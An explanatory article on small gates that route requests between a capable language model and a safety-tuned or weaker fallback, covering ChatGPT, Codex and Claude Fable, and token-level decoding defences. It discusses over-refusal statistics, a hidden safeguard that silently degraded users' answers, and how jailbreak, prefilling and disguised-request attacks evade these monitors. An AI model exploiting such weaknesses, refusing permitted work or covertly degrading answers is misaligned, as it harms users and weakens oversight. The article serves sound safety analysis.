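# Small learned gates that choose between a capable language model and a safety-tuned one

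## What the gate does and why two models are used

Some AI systems use two language models to serve the same user: a highly capable one, and one that responds more cautiously or has less knowledge of dangerous subjects. A small learned component, the gate, chooses which model produces the output. Research papers also call the gate an arbiter, a router or a switch.

Suppose a pharmacology student asks such a system how a component of snake venom led to the blood-pressure drug captopril. The gate first scores the message from 0 to 1 for how closely it resembles dangerous requests. Because the message mentions venom and its effect on the human body, it gets a high score, say 0.83. This is above the operator's limit of 0.70, so the system sends the message to the safety-tuned model, which explains how chemists arrived at the drug. The student also sees a notice that a different model has answered.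 If the score had been 0.40, the capable model would have replied and the student would have seen no notice.

The figures are illustrative, but products do work this way. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that many flagged requests to Claude Fable models go to a less capable model. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives captopril as an example of legitimate research that looks dangerous. To develop the drug, scientists isolated toxic components of venom that crash blood pressure in humans.

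The base model is the capable model, which answers unless the gate intervenes. It may be paired with a safety expert, a model or add-on trained to respond cautiously. When the gate intervenes, the safety expert takes over or influences the output. Some papers call the safety expert a guard or guardian model. Deployed products usually use a fallback model instead, which is a complete second model that answers the request in place of the base model.

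### Tokens, activations and scores

A language model writes in word pieces called tokens. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. After "The capital of France is", nearly all of the probability falls on "Paris". An engineer can use these probabilities to compare or mix two models that share a vocabulary, one token at a time. In a mixture, the guidance strength (alpha) is the weight on the safety expert's probabilities. If the base model gives a token a probability of 0.60 and the expert gives it 0.10, the mixture gives it 0.15 when alpha is 0.9.

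To compute those probabilities, the network turns the text into long lists of numbers at each layer, called hidden activations. A small classifier can learn to detect harmful content from them. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned factor, adds up the results and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) use such probes at Anthropic in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. Because a single odd token could set off the probe, the team trains it on scores averaged over a sliding window of tokens.

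The threshold is the score above which the gate fires. A false alarm occurs when the gate fires on a harmless request, and a miss occurs when it does not fire on a harmful one. For a given gate, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Developers choose the threshold using a calibration set, which consists of labelled examples kept separate from the training data. The direction of the score can differ between systems. In *HiRoute* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the score is the probability that a request is safe, and requests above the threshold skip the safety branch. Raising the threshold therefore sends more requests through the safety branch, which generally makes the system safer but can make it less useful.

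### Attacks and over-refusal

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. The attack success rate is the share of attack prompts that get the result the attacker wanted, and it depends heavily on who or what judges success. *MoGU* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) scored the same answers in two ways. A language model rated their harmfulness from 1 to 5, and a phrase-matching rule counted an attack as successful if the answer lacked the expected harmless phrases. For one automated attack on the undefended model Vicuna, the average harmfulness was 4.74, but the rule counted only 32% of attempts as successes. When a defence altered how another model, Falcon, received its input, the same attack scored 1.30 for harmfulness but had an 84% success rate. Readers comparing attack success rates across papers therefore need to check how each paper judged success.

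Over-refusal means refusing or weakening answers to legitimate requests. It is related to false alarms but is a property of the whole system. The safety-tuned model may still answer well when the gate wrongly sends it a legitimate request, and the base model may refuse a legitimate request even when the gate does not fire. Similarly, a harmful request that the gate misses is still subject to whatever safety training the base model has, while one that the gate catches can still draw a harmful answer if the safety-tuned model is poorly trained. A reviewer therefore cannot judge how the system treats its users from the gate's error rates alone.

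### What caution costs

An alternative to a gate is to train the capable model itself to be careful. But this training changes the model's weights, the learned numbers that produce all of its behaviour, so it can damage abilities unrelated to safety. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model, which had already learned to reason at length, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. Harmful answers fell from 60.4% to 0.8% of test questions, but average accuracy on three mathematics and science benchmarks also fell, from 63.4% to 32.5%. That is below the 40.8% the model scored before it was trained to reason. Training instead on a dataset with long reasoning before each refusal left accuracy at 56.3% but harmful answers at 30.8%. The examples in the first dataset all contained the same short piece of reasoning, so some of the accuracy loss may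 come from a learned habit of reasoning briefly.

Safety methods that don't retrain the base model can be just as indiscriminate if they apply to every request. Du and colleagues gave several models 800 harmless instructions and measured how often the replies contained refusal phrases. SafeDecoding, a method that raises the probability of refusal tokens, increased the rate on Vicuna from 3.63% to 39.50%. Adding examples of safe behaviour to the prompt increased the rate on Llama 2 from 14% to 92.25%. With their own gate, the rate was 2.05% on Vicuna and 16.50% on Llama 2.

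Refusals matter because they give a legitimate user no help. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, grades helpfulness on a four-point scale and gives a flat refusal the lowest mark because it provides no value.

A gate is meant to bring in the safety-tuned model only where caution helps, so that other answers don't get worse. The best evidence for gating comes from comparing it with always-on caution on the same base model. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (Shen, Lv and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison for Llama 3.1. The model's accuracy on school mathematics problems was 81.5% without any defence, 68.7% with SafeDecoding, which is always on, and 78.8% with a gated safety expert. The two defences used different experts, so the whole difference cannot be attributed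 to the gate. The gated model also gave fewer useful answers than the undefended one to harmless requests worded to look malicious, scoring 16.5% compared with 22.0%.

Some products use a second model because the first model's capability is itself the concern. Anthropic worries that Fable's capability in biology could help someone build a weapon, so its fallback model is one that knows less. The company says that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed general access to Fable by weeks or months. Using a broad gate with a weaker fallback model allowed an earlier release but caused many false alarms for biologists.

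### One well-trained model

Safety training now lowers reasoning scores less than it did in the first measurements. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the safety tax as the drop in a model's average score on harmless reasoning tasks after safety training, or zero if the score did not drop. In its method, each training step combines an update for safety with an update for correct reasoning. Where the two conflict, the method removes the part of the safety update that opposes the reasoning update. A 14-billion-parameter model trained this way kept its average on mathematics, coding and knowledge tests (73.35 before, 73.84 after), and a 7-billion-parameter model lost less than a point.

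So loss of ability should be measured in each case, and the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) likewise advises against assuming it is unavoidable. Over-refusal has been harder to prevent. In a separate comparison, Sun and colleagues raised their model's average safety score from 51.7 to 96.1, but wrongful refusals of harmless requests rose from 4.7% to 22.3% despite training meant to prevent them.

A single model can also learn to give partial but safe answers, rather than only complying fully or refusing. Yuan and colleagues reward a model for the product of its answer's safety and helpfulness scores, so an unsafe answer gets no reward and a partial but safe one gets some. They trained two versions of a model that differed only in whether they used this method or refusal training. Human reviewers found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained one in 30%, with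 safety about equal (0.90 against 0.87). Yuan and colleagues also describe an older OpenAI model that fully answered a technical question about igniting pyrotechnics, then refused a slightly more suspicious wording of the same question. A gate that reads only the user's message may have the same problem, because it also has to judge intent from the wording alone.

These results leave two arguments for a separate component. First, training the weights fixes one balance between helpfulness and caution, as Overman and Bayati (2025) point out in *Conformal Arbitrage*, whereas an operator can move a threshold after release. Setting their switch takes only a few hundred logged examples. Second, trained-in safety can wear off. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) used a standard form of preference training to cut the success rate of one jailbreak from 41.1% to 2.7%, averaged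 over three models, with little loss of ability. Further training on ordinary, harmless instructions raised the rate to 43.6%. Most of the gain was lost, though the rate was still well below the 73.5% for models that had only the second training. After that further training, a probe that blocked suspicious answers cut average jailbreak success on one of the models from 50.0% to 4.2%.

### Plain blocking

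That probe did the job of a guard classifier, a model that only labels text as harmful or harmless. It is not a gate in the sense used above, because no second model answered. A system can use the same classifier either to block a request or to switch to a second model, which then answers the user. Fable, for example, blocks attempts to extract its reasoning and does not fall back to another model.

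| Request | Switching to a second model | Blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, classifier quiet | The base model answers | The base model answers |
| Harmless, false alarm | The second model answers, perhaps less well | The user gets no answer |
| Harmful, caught | The second model must decline or answer safely | The attacker gets no answer |
| Harmful, missed | Only the base model's own training remains | Only the base model's own training remains |

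Blocking does better in the third row, since there is no second answer that could go wrong, and it needs no second model. It is hard to improve on where false alarms are rare. Cunningham and colleagues guard against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and their system flagged 0.05% of exchanges in a trial on real traffic. That share includes harmful requests, so it is not a false alarm rate. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, no attacker got the system to answer all eight target questions in detail comparable to an unprotected model's. The case for switching to a second model gets stronger as the guarded subject widens to include a lot of legitimate work, as most of biology does.

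### Where the switch can sit

A request-level gate chooses which model answers the whole message, as in the student's case. A token-level gate chooses again at each token, so the safety expert can take over halfway through a sentence. An internal gate takes the base model's hidden activations as input and switches or weights components inside the network, as MoGU does with one component trained to comply and another trained to refuse.

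The first of four questions for anyone who builds or reviews a gate is where the switch is placed. Its placement largely determines how much access to the models the builder needs. Overman and Bayati's request-level switch works with two models available only through a company's interface, whereas Shen and colleagues' method needs the token probabilities of both models at every step, and MoGU needs the weights.

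A gate can read text or hidden activations, and its position does not determine which. HiRoute, for example, reads hidden activations but decides once per request. Guan and colleagues compared classifiers that read text with probes that read activations, setting each to a target of 1% false alarms on harmless answers. The best text classifier caught 95.1% of harmful answers, while one of the better probes caught 89.6% and took much less compute to run.

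A gate threshold chosen on one set of examples may give a different false alarm rate on another. In the same comparison, the text classifier's actual false alarm rate was 2.1% and the probe's was 3.9%, almost four times the target.

As evidence that the gate decides correctly, developers can offer error rates on labelled requests held out of training, or results from people paid to try to break the system. In restricted settings they can offer a certificate, which is a mathematical proof that the gate classifies every point in a stated region correctly. A reviewer then has to ask whether the test requests resemble what users and attackers will send, or whether the region covers it.

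## Switching whole requests to another model

A request-level gate is the easiest kind to add to an existing product, because neither model has to change. OpenAI has used such gates in ChatGPT and in its coding agent Codex, and Anthropic uses them in Claude. ChatGPT's second model was meant to handle delicate subjects better. In Codex and Claude, the second model would be less useful to a wrongdoer, so each kind of gating error has different consequences than it does in ChatGPT.

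### ChatGPT and signs of distress

OpenAI began testing a safety router in ChatGPT in September 2025, and users of an older model, GPT-4o, reacted strongly. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that when a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics, ChatGPT might switch to a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, or to a GPT-5 model designed to take extra care (quoted in Willison, 2025). He said that the router decided separately for each message, so the user's usual model could return for the next one, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. He did not mention an automatic notice or a way to turn the routing off.

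ChatGPT already had a router for other purposes. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), it chose between a fast model and a reasoning model based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools needed and any explicit request to think hard. OpenAI kept training it on signals such as when users switched models, which responses they preferred and whether answers were correct. User preference would be a poor training signal for deciding when to switch models for a user in distress, since that person may prefer an answer that agrees with them to one that helps.

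OpenAI had been sending the sensitive parts of conversations, such as those showing acute distress, to reasoning models. By October 2025 it had announced in *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) that GPT-5 Instant would answer instead whenever the user had selected the automatic mode or a non-reasoning model, because a reasoning model can keep a person in crisis waiting. OpenAI took advice from mental health experts on the changes, which were meant to help ChatGPT calm the conversation and direct people to crisis services.

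The same document describes a coarser switch based on the user's predicted age. OpenAI was building a system to predict whether a user is under 18. Users it identifies as minors get a more protected version of ChatGPT, as do users for whom the prediction is uncertain. Adults can verify their age to switch out of it.

It is unclear whether ChatGPT still switches models for distressed users now that GPT-6.2 is out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety update from October, includes mental health tests of the models themselves, some with simulated adversarial users. If the default model did well on such tests, switching to a specialist would be less necessary, but OpenAI would have reason to run the tests with or without a router.

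### Codex and suspected cyberattacks

Codex writes and runs code, so one request can lead to a long series of actions. GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as having High cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. By OpenAI's definition, such a model removes bottlenecks to cyber operations at scale. The company had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this but could not rule it out.

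Requests about computer security often don't reveal their purpose. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks the model to find vulnerabilities in some code. The user may intend to repair the code or to break into a system that runs it.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage monitor for the model. A fast classifier first decided whether content was related to cybersecurity. OpenAI set its threshold to catch at least 90% of such content, so up to 10% could pass without further inspection. A slower reasoning model then sorted the content the classifier caught into harmful actions, such as stealing credentials; high-risk dual-use work, such as complex exploitation techniques; and low-risk work. The monitor covered prompts, tool calls and outputs, so the agent's work could be flagged even if the request looked harmless.

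OpenAI used the results to send some high-risk traffic to a less capable model, which Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, identifies as GPT-5.2. The banner he quotes told users that their conversations had multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk and that responses might take longer, but it did not mention another model.

The second stage made many errors on a deliberately hard test set, which included borderline cases and jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. It caught 77.8% of the user prompts it should have flagged, but only 37.1% of its flags on prompts were correct. For the model's responses, the figures were 88.8% and 24.1%. These figures don't apply to ordinary traffic, where the mix of requests is very different. OpenAI had chosen to catch as much as possible and accepted that the safeguards would sometimes obstruct low-risk work.

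A gate that scores one request at a time also has trouble with harm that builds up gradually. OpenAI concluded from its threat analysis that serious cyber risk is better judged from whole operations than from single actions, so it kept a running record for each account. People who often used high-risk functions had to verify their identity through the Trusted Access for Cyber programme to keep the advanced capabilities.

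OpenAI later moved away from automatic switching, at least in the safeguards it describes publicly. In June 2026, it told users that some GPT-5.6 answers would pause for an additional safety check, then either continue or be replaced by a message that the content could not be shown. During the pause, users might be able to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model without this check. OpenAI promised that the check would not silently switch models in Codex. If an account had made many risky requests recently, OpenAI could temporarily apply the check to every request from that account to the two stronger GPT-5.6 models, whatever the subject.

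In a later revision of that help page, OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, users can no longer retry with a faster model, and the answer either continues or is withheld. For developers who use OpenAI's API, requests are simply blocked. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* lists two consequences for users of its specialised cyber models, an error message, which some customers can receive partway through an answer, and temporary loss of access. OpenAI notes on the same page that the safeguards in Codex are different.

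In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which offers an alternative to switching to a second model. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained Astra so that its refusal boundary can be made more conservative for users flagged as potentially high risk. These users keep the same model, but it declines a wider range of dual-use requests. Classifiers can also stop activity that looks unauthorised, and Fast Company Middle East reported that OpenAI acknowledged these checks can pause legitimate work.

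This design relies more on the model's own training, which can get worse between versions. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI adjusted the refusal boundaries of both GPT-6.2 models for high-risk requests after it found that they resisted jailbreaks less well. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused requests about evading screening when the separate biology classifiers were disabled, though every variant with the full production safeguards refused them. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every such request even without the classifiers. It is unclear whether Codex still automatically sends any GPT-6.2 traffic to a weaker model.

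### Claude Fable and its fallback models

Anthropic's switch is the best documented of the three, and it works the same way for Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Classifiers check every request and, Anthropic warns, everything else the model reads, including files, web search results and Claude's memory of earlier conversations. A web page that the user has never seen can therefore trigger the switch.

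The topic determines which model takes over. Anthropic has since added similar switches to some of its Opus models (Anthropic, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*), so a fallback model for Fable can have its own fallback.

| Flagged topic | User chose Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2 | User chose Opus 5.5 | User chose Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
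| Dual-use biology | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers | No switch; safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.8 |
| Building frontier language models | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers | No switch |
| Extracting the model's reasoning | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

The biology row shows how Anthropic bases the gate on a model's capability. Opus 5 is better at biology than Opus 4.8, but Anthropic considers it less capable than Fable 5 at the long research projects that could lead to significant risk, so it lets Opus 5 answer these biology questions itself. Opus 5.5 is more capable than Opus 5, and its biology classifiers resemble Fable's.

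After a switch in the Claude apps, the user sees a notice, and a label on the response shows which model wrote it. Opus then stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user chooses Fable again. Switching back may not help, because the original request is still in the conversation and can trigger the classifier again. Editing the earlier message often helps. Opus has safeguards too, so it may also block the request.

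Users can turn off the automatic switch but not the classifiers. With the switch off, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and the user can reword the message or send it to a weaker model by hand. The API does not switch models by default, so a flagged request returns a refusal unless the developer has set up a fallback model.

The switch can also happen partway through an answer. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a developer guide published at launch, describes two cases. If the classifier fires before Fable has produced any output, the user receives an answer from Opus. If it fires later, the system keeps the text already sent, marks the boundary and has Opus continue from that point. Later turns in the conversation go straight to Opus, whereas a token-level gate could return control to the first model a few words later.

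A late switch can only limit the text that comes after it. The user still has whatever Fable wrote before the classifier fired, and Opus can build on it. A system that held back the answer until the check was complete would avoid this, but would make every user wait.

For anyone building a similar gate, the guide also shows how many small decisions are involved:

- When several agents work on one task, only the agent whose request was flagged moves to Opus. The finished work may therefore come from two models.
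- The fallback setting applies to a single API call. A retry button or a follow-up call that omits it will produce a refusal where the user expected an answer from Opus.
- If Opus is overloaded or over its rate limit, the refusal stands, and the system recommends a model to retry. A failure of the second model does not send the request back to Fable.
- A tool call that the switch cuts off in the middle is unusable, so the developer's software has to discard it.

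### A better-suited model or a weaker one

A builder who switches requests to a second model so that a topic is handled better needs evidence that the second model does handle it better. OpenAI had some evidence for ChatGPT. On its test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040, where lower is better. A sycophantic model may reinforce a distressed person's harmful belief. But in the same report, the fast model did significantly worse than GPT-4o at avoiding threatening hate speech. OpenAI was also still developing its measures of emotional dependency and distress, so a month before the routing began, its published evidence on how the models handled distress was indirect.

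When a fallback model is used because it is weaker, it reduces risk only as far as it is worse at the dangerous task. OpenAI tested GPT-5.3-Codex and the reasoning version of GPT-5.2 on 11 simulated network attacks, with 16 attempts at each. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded at least once in ten of them and GPT-5.2 in seven. Irregular, an outside security lab, measured higher success rates for GPT-5.2. On its network attack challenges, GPT-5.2 succeeded 100% of the time and GPT-5.3-Codex 86%. On finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, GPT-5.2 succeeded 80% of the time and GPT-5.3-Codex 72%. Irregular ran the two models in different software, which may explain some of the difference, but the results suggest that rerouting to GPT-5.2 withheld little capability on some kinds of attack.

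False alarms do little harm when the second model is also good at ordinary conversation. Suppose a novelist asks ChatGPT for help with a scene about grief, and the router misclassifies it as a personal crisis. The novelist gets a capable model with a more careful tone, perhaps after a delay, and the usual model may return with the next message. A miss does more harm, usually to the user, because a person in acute distress keeps talking to a model less suited to the situation. This difference favours a low threshold for switching to such a second model.

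In Claude and Codex, a false alarm gives someone with a legitimate task a less capable model. A toxicologist with a textbook question may notice no difference, but one with a hard research problem may lose the only model that could have solved it. Anthropic updated its biology classifier in August 2026 but still advises against using Fable for professional biology research. OpenAI says false alarms also add to the cases its reviewers must go through and can delay the detection of real attackers. A miss gives an attacker the strongest model available, and any harm is likely to fall on other people.

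Improving the second model also affects the two designs differently. A better specialist helps everyone the gate sends to it, whether or not the gate was right, while a better general fallback model helps attackers as well as wrongly flagged users. Anthropic's Fable, for example, fell back to Opus 4.8 on biology at launch and now falls back to Opus 5. Flagged biologists get better answers as a result, but the change is safe only if Anthropic is right about the limits of what Opus 5 can do.

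### The dispute over hidden safeguards

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with visible fallbacks for cybersecurity and biology. When a request looked like work on building frontier language models, a safeguard could instead degrade or alter the answer without notifying the user. The launch guide by Bricken and colleagues lists three categories of blocked request, and building frontier models is not among them.

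WinBuzzer describes the target as distillation, the use of a large model's outputs to train a smaller or competing one. Anthropic's announcement, which the article quotes, refers to frontier LLM development, a wider category that includes building training infrastructure. Anthropic now blocks attempts to extract Fable's reasoning, which could be used for distillation, but switches models for requests involving frontier development.

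Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but people objected immediately because the affected users included those whose job is to study or build such models. Dean W. Ball, who writes on AI policy, said on launch day that the safeguard could silently damage all sorts of work, including some of his own. Nathan Lambert, a researcher on open models, called it appalling to lose access to the best models in an underhand way. Two days after the launch, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong trade-off" and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as requests on the other two subjects already did.

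The strongest reason to tell users when an answer has been altered is that they cannot otherwise interpret it. A researcher measuring Fable's ability on machine learning tasks would record the altered answers as the model's own mistakes. An engineer setting up a training run might act on a weakened recommendation and have no reason to doubt it. With a notice, either can discard the answer, reword the request or use another model. A hidden false alarm is therefore more harmful than a visible one, even if both produce the same text.

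Visibility also helps the developer correct the gate. Anthropic asks users to report wrongly blocked requests and uses the reports to narrow its classifiers. Users who don't know that a safeguard has intervened won't know to report its mistakes, so a hidden gate can keep making them.

The argument for hiding a switch is that a notice helps attackers. If users are told whenever a request is flagged, an attacker can see which wordings get through and adjust the next attempt. Without a notice, an attacker who gets a worse answer can't tell whether the safeguard was triggered or the model just did badly. Anthropic warned that visible safeguards may be easier to get around, and that making them visible might cause more false alarms while it tuned the classifiers. False alarms could increase because a developer who expects users to probe the safeguard may flag a wider range of requests.

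This argument would be more convincing if Anthropic had applied it consistently. From the first day, it showed notices for cybersecurity and biology, where it fears catastrophic misuse. If it could accept the added risk of probing there, it is hard to see why language model development needed more secrecy. Developers can also make probing expensive without misleading anyone, such as by charging for some blocked requests, as Anthropic now does.

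A developer can also choose how much to reveal in a notice. An honest user mainly needs to know that a different model answered. The launch version of the API could also name the category of classifier that fired, which helps a developer pick a suitable fallback model but gives an attacker a little more information. Even the basic argument for secrecy is weak for ChatGPT, because few people talking about their distress are trying to defeat the router.

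Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, complained that Fable's safeguard restricted outsiders who want to use the best models more than it restricted Anthropic's own frontier research. This objection applies whether or not users can see the safeguard, because outsiders who know they have been given a weaker model still have to work with it.

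## Switching at every token

Token-level safety gates can switch a reply back to the base model after a word or two. They build on an earlier method that had no gate and mixed the two models' probabilities at the start of every reply.

### Changing the first words of a reply

A jailbroken model still gives some probability to refusing, as Xu, Jiang and colleagues found in *SafeDecoding* (2024). Under one automated attack, the model Vicuna was most likely to begin its reply with "Sure", but "I", "Sorry" and "As", which often open a refusal, were still among the leading candidates. To strengthen such tokens, the team collected the model's own refusals of 36 harmful requests and fine-tuned a copy of the model on them. This copy is the safety expert. The method then gives each candidate token a new score:

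p = p_base + α(p_expert − p_base)

Here p_base and p_expert are the probabilities that the two models give the token, and alpha is the guidance strength. Suppose the base model gives "Sure" 0.70 and "I" 0.20, while the expert gives them 0.10 and 0.80. With alpha at 0.5, the scores are 0.40 and 0.50, so the reply begins with "I". Xu and colleagues set alpha to 3, so the scores are no longer a mixture of the two models' probabilities, and "Sure" scores −1.10 while "I" scores 2.00.

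SafeDecoding considers only tokens that both models rank highly, and it changes only the first two tokens of each reply. Changing two tokens can be enough because a model tends to continue a reply the way it began. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured this in *SecDecoding* with 100 jailbreak prompts collected from real users. When they forced the reply to begin with "I'm", attack success fell from 85% to 19% on Qwen2 and from 85% to 38% on Vicuna.

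SafeDecoding worked well against the attacks of its time. One of them, GCG, automatically searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply. SafeDecoding cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 100% to 4%, as measured by checking replies for refusal phrases, and each token took 7% longer to generate. But in 31 of 250 replies, the model first refused and then complied after SafeDecoding had stopped intervening.

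Attackers can also skip the opening of the model's answer with a prefilling attack, in which they write the first words of a compliant answer and have the model continue. Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025) tested this in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* by prefilling 20 tokens of a harmful answer. Vicuna continued harmfully in 68.8% of cases both without a defence and with SafeDecoding.

### Checking agreement throughout the reply

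Wang, Zhu and Cheng's own method, SSD, operates throughout the reply. Its expert is TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model that they trained to return to a refusal even after a harmful opening. Such a small expert takes little compute to train and run, but it is poor at most other tasks. When they mixed it into a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 with a fixed alpha, a high value made the larger model worse at mathematics and a low one gave too little protection.

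SSD therefore changes how it mixes the models according to how often they agree. The small model drafts three tokens, and the large model checks all three in a single pass. This technique, speculative sampling, saves time whenever the drafts are acceptable. SSD counts the accepted drafts in each block of seven tokens:

- If five or more of the first seven match, SSD stays in its normal mode. It chooses among tokens that both models rank highly, with a low alpha (0.3 for Llama 2), and uses the base model's own list if that model's favourites are missing.
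- If four or fewer match, it moves to a cautious mode. It then considers the top tokens of either model, with alpha at 0.8, so a refusal can win even if the base model ranks it low.

The required share of matches starts at 0.6 and falls by 0.1 after each block in which the mode stays the same, because the two models agree more as the text gets longer. SSD starts in the normal mode, so the cautious mode cannot begin before the eighth token.

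With 20 prefilled tokens, SSD reduced harmful continuations on Vicuna from 68.8% to 10.3%. It also cut the time per token by 29% on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. But that model's score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, fell from 32.3 to 26.5.

Part of that loss probably comes from the signal itself. The two models can disagree because the request is dangerous or because a small model can't do the mathematics. *CoGate* (2026), a paper on generating secure code, describes this limitation in related methods, where the difference between the expert and the base model doesn't show how confident the expert is at that step. An expert that strongly favours a refusal can be as far from the base model as one that spreads its probability over a dozen wrong numbers.

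### A running total of disagreement

The gate in Neuron-Guided Safe Decoding (NGSD), which Shen and colleagues published in February 2026, also relies on disagreement, but it can leave the base model's choice entirely alone. At each token it computes

I = ½ × the sum of |p_base − p_expert| over the whole vocabulary

The result is 0 if the two models give identical probabilities and 1 if they have no likely tokens in common. In the example with "Sure" and "I", the models differ by 0.60 on each word. If they agree on everything else, the disagreement is half of 1.20, or 0.60.

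The gate then adds this figure to a running total, v, after shrinking the old total:

v = (1 − 1/τ)v + I

The constant τ (tau) controls how long earlier disagreement counts toward the running total, v. If v reaches the threshold, the gate fires, and the system chooses that token from a mixture of both models and resets v. Otherwise the system uses the base model's most probable token. The "single neuron" in the paper's title is this running total, which builds up and resets like the voltage in a nerve cell. It is not a neuron inside the language model and has no trained weights; all the safety training is in the expert.

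Suppose tau is 2, the threshold is 1 and v starts at 0. Each step halves the old total and adds the new disagreement.

| Token | Disagreement | Running total | Who chooses the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | Base model |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.25 | Base model |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.825 | Base model |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.0125 | Both models, then v returns to 0 |

A steady disagreement of 0.3 would never fire this gate. The total would rise to 0.3, then 0.45, then 0.525, and level off at 0.6, where each halving removes as much as the new disagreement adds. In general, v settles at tau times the disagreement, so with these settings only a steady disagreement above 0.5 can fire the gate. A steady disagreement of 0.6 would fire it at every third token.

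Another weakness of these settings is that the base model almost always chooses the first token of a reply, because v starts at 0 and even a disagreement of 0.9 can't reach the threshold alone. One of Shen and colleagues' sample outputs follows this pattern, though they don't state the tau they used. In it, Vicuna agrees to a harmful request, announces the guide the attacker wanted, and only then refuses. After each firing, the reset usually returns the next token to the base model as well, so NGSD depends on the base model to continue a refusal that the expert has started.

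### How much the expert can change

Even when the gate fires, the expert may not change the token. If the base model gives token A a higher probability than token B, mixing multiplies the gap by 1 − α. The expert can add at most α in favour of B, and only if it gives B a probability of 1. So B can overtake A only if the base model's original gap is smaller than α/(1 − α).

At an alpha of 0.1, this limit is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, so the expert can change the choice only when it is nearly a tie. At 0.9 the limit is 9, far above any possible margin, so a confident enough expert can change any choice. In the running example, "Sure" leads "I" by 0.50. At an alpha of 0.1, "Sure" still wins, 0.64 to 0.26, but at 0.9 it loses, 0.16 to 0.74.

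NGSD uses exactly these two values and picks one of them before the reply begins. The base model rates the user's prompt from 0 to 10 on four scales: how dangerous the subject is (severity), how far the user wants practical instructions (actionability), how much the wording tries to get around safeguards (evasion), and how specifically it identifies a real target (targeting). The overall risk is the higher of two numbers, the severity score alone or

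severity/2 + (the two highest of the other three scores)/4

If the result is above 5, alpha is 0.9 for the whole reply; otherwise it is 0.1. A prompt that scores 4 for severity, 8 for actionability, 2 for evasion and 0 for targeting gets 2 + 10/4 = 4.5, so the expert has little influence. If the evasion score were 6, the result would be 5.5 and the expert would have almost full control whenever the gate fired.

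Under the formula, a severity of 6 or more always leads to the high alpha, whatever the other scores are, and a severity of 0 never does. The rating model is instructed to treat biological and chemical harm as severe subjects and to disregard any educational purpose. A pharmacology student who asks about a toxin could therefore get the high alpha simply because of the subject.

The rating also comes from the model that the attacker is trying to fool. If a disguised request gets a score of 5 or less, the gate can fire repeatedly without changing much. A prefilling attack is easier to catch in this respect because the harmful request is usually undisguised.

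Shen and colleagues' results suggest that the rating improves helpfulness more than safety. When they removed the rating and fixed alpha at 0.75, three automated attacks on Vicuna succeeded 4%, 8% and 2% of the time, compared with 4%, 6% and 2% for the full method. But they found no single alpha that kept the model both safe and useful. They did not test the rating without the gate, so it is unclear how much the gate adds once the prompt has a rating.

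### NGSD against the earlier methods

Shen and colleagues tested NGSD on Vicuna, which has weak safety training, and on the more recent Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, each with a small expert of about 1 billion parameters. The table gives some of their results as percentages. PAIR is an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the harmful request. The last column is the share of harmless requests, worded to look malicious, that got a useful answer. Lower is better for the three attacks, and higher for the last two columns.

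| Model and defence | GCG | PAIR | Prefilling, 20 tokens | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Useful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, none | 96 | 76 | 67.3 | 21.5 | 79.2 |
| Vicuna, SafeDecoding | 0 | 4 | 67.3 | 10.5 | 49.9 |
| Vicuna, SSD | 24 | 28 | 32.1 | 13.6 | 66.2 |
| Vicuna, NGSD | 4 | 6 | 3.9 | 17.8 | 65.0 |
| Llama 3.1, none | 0 | 10 | 49.4 | 81.5 | 22.0 |
| Llama 3.1, SafeDecoding | 0 | 8 | 46.1 | 68.7 | 29.7 |
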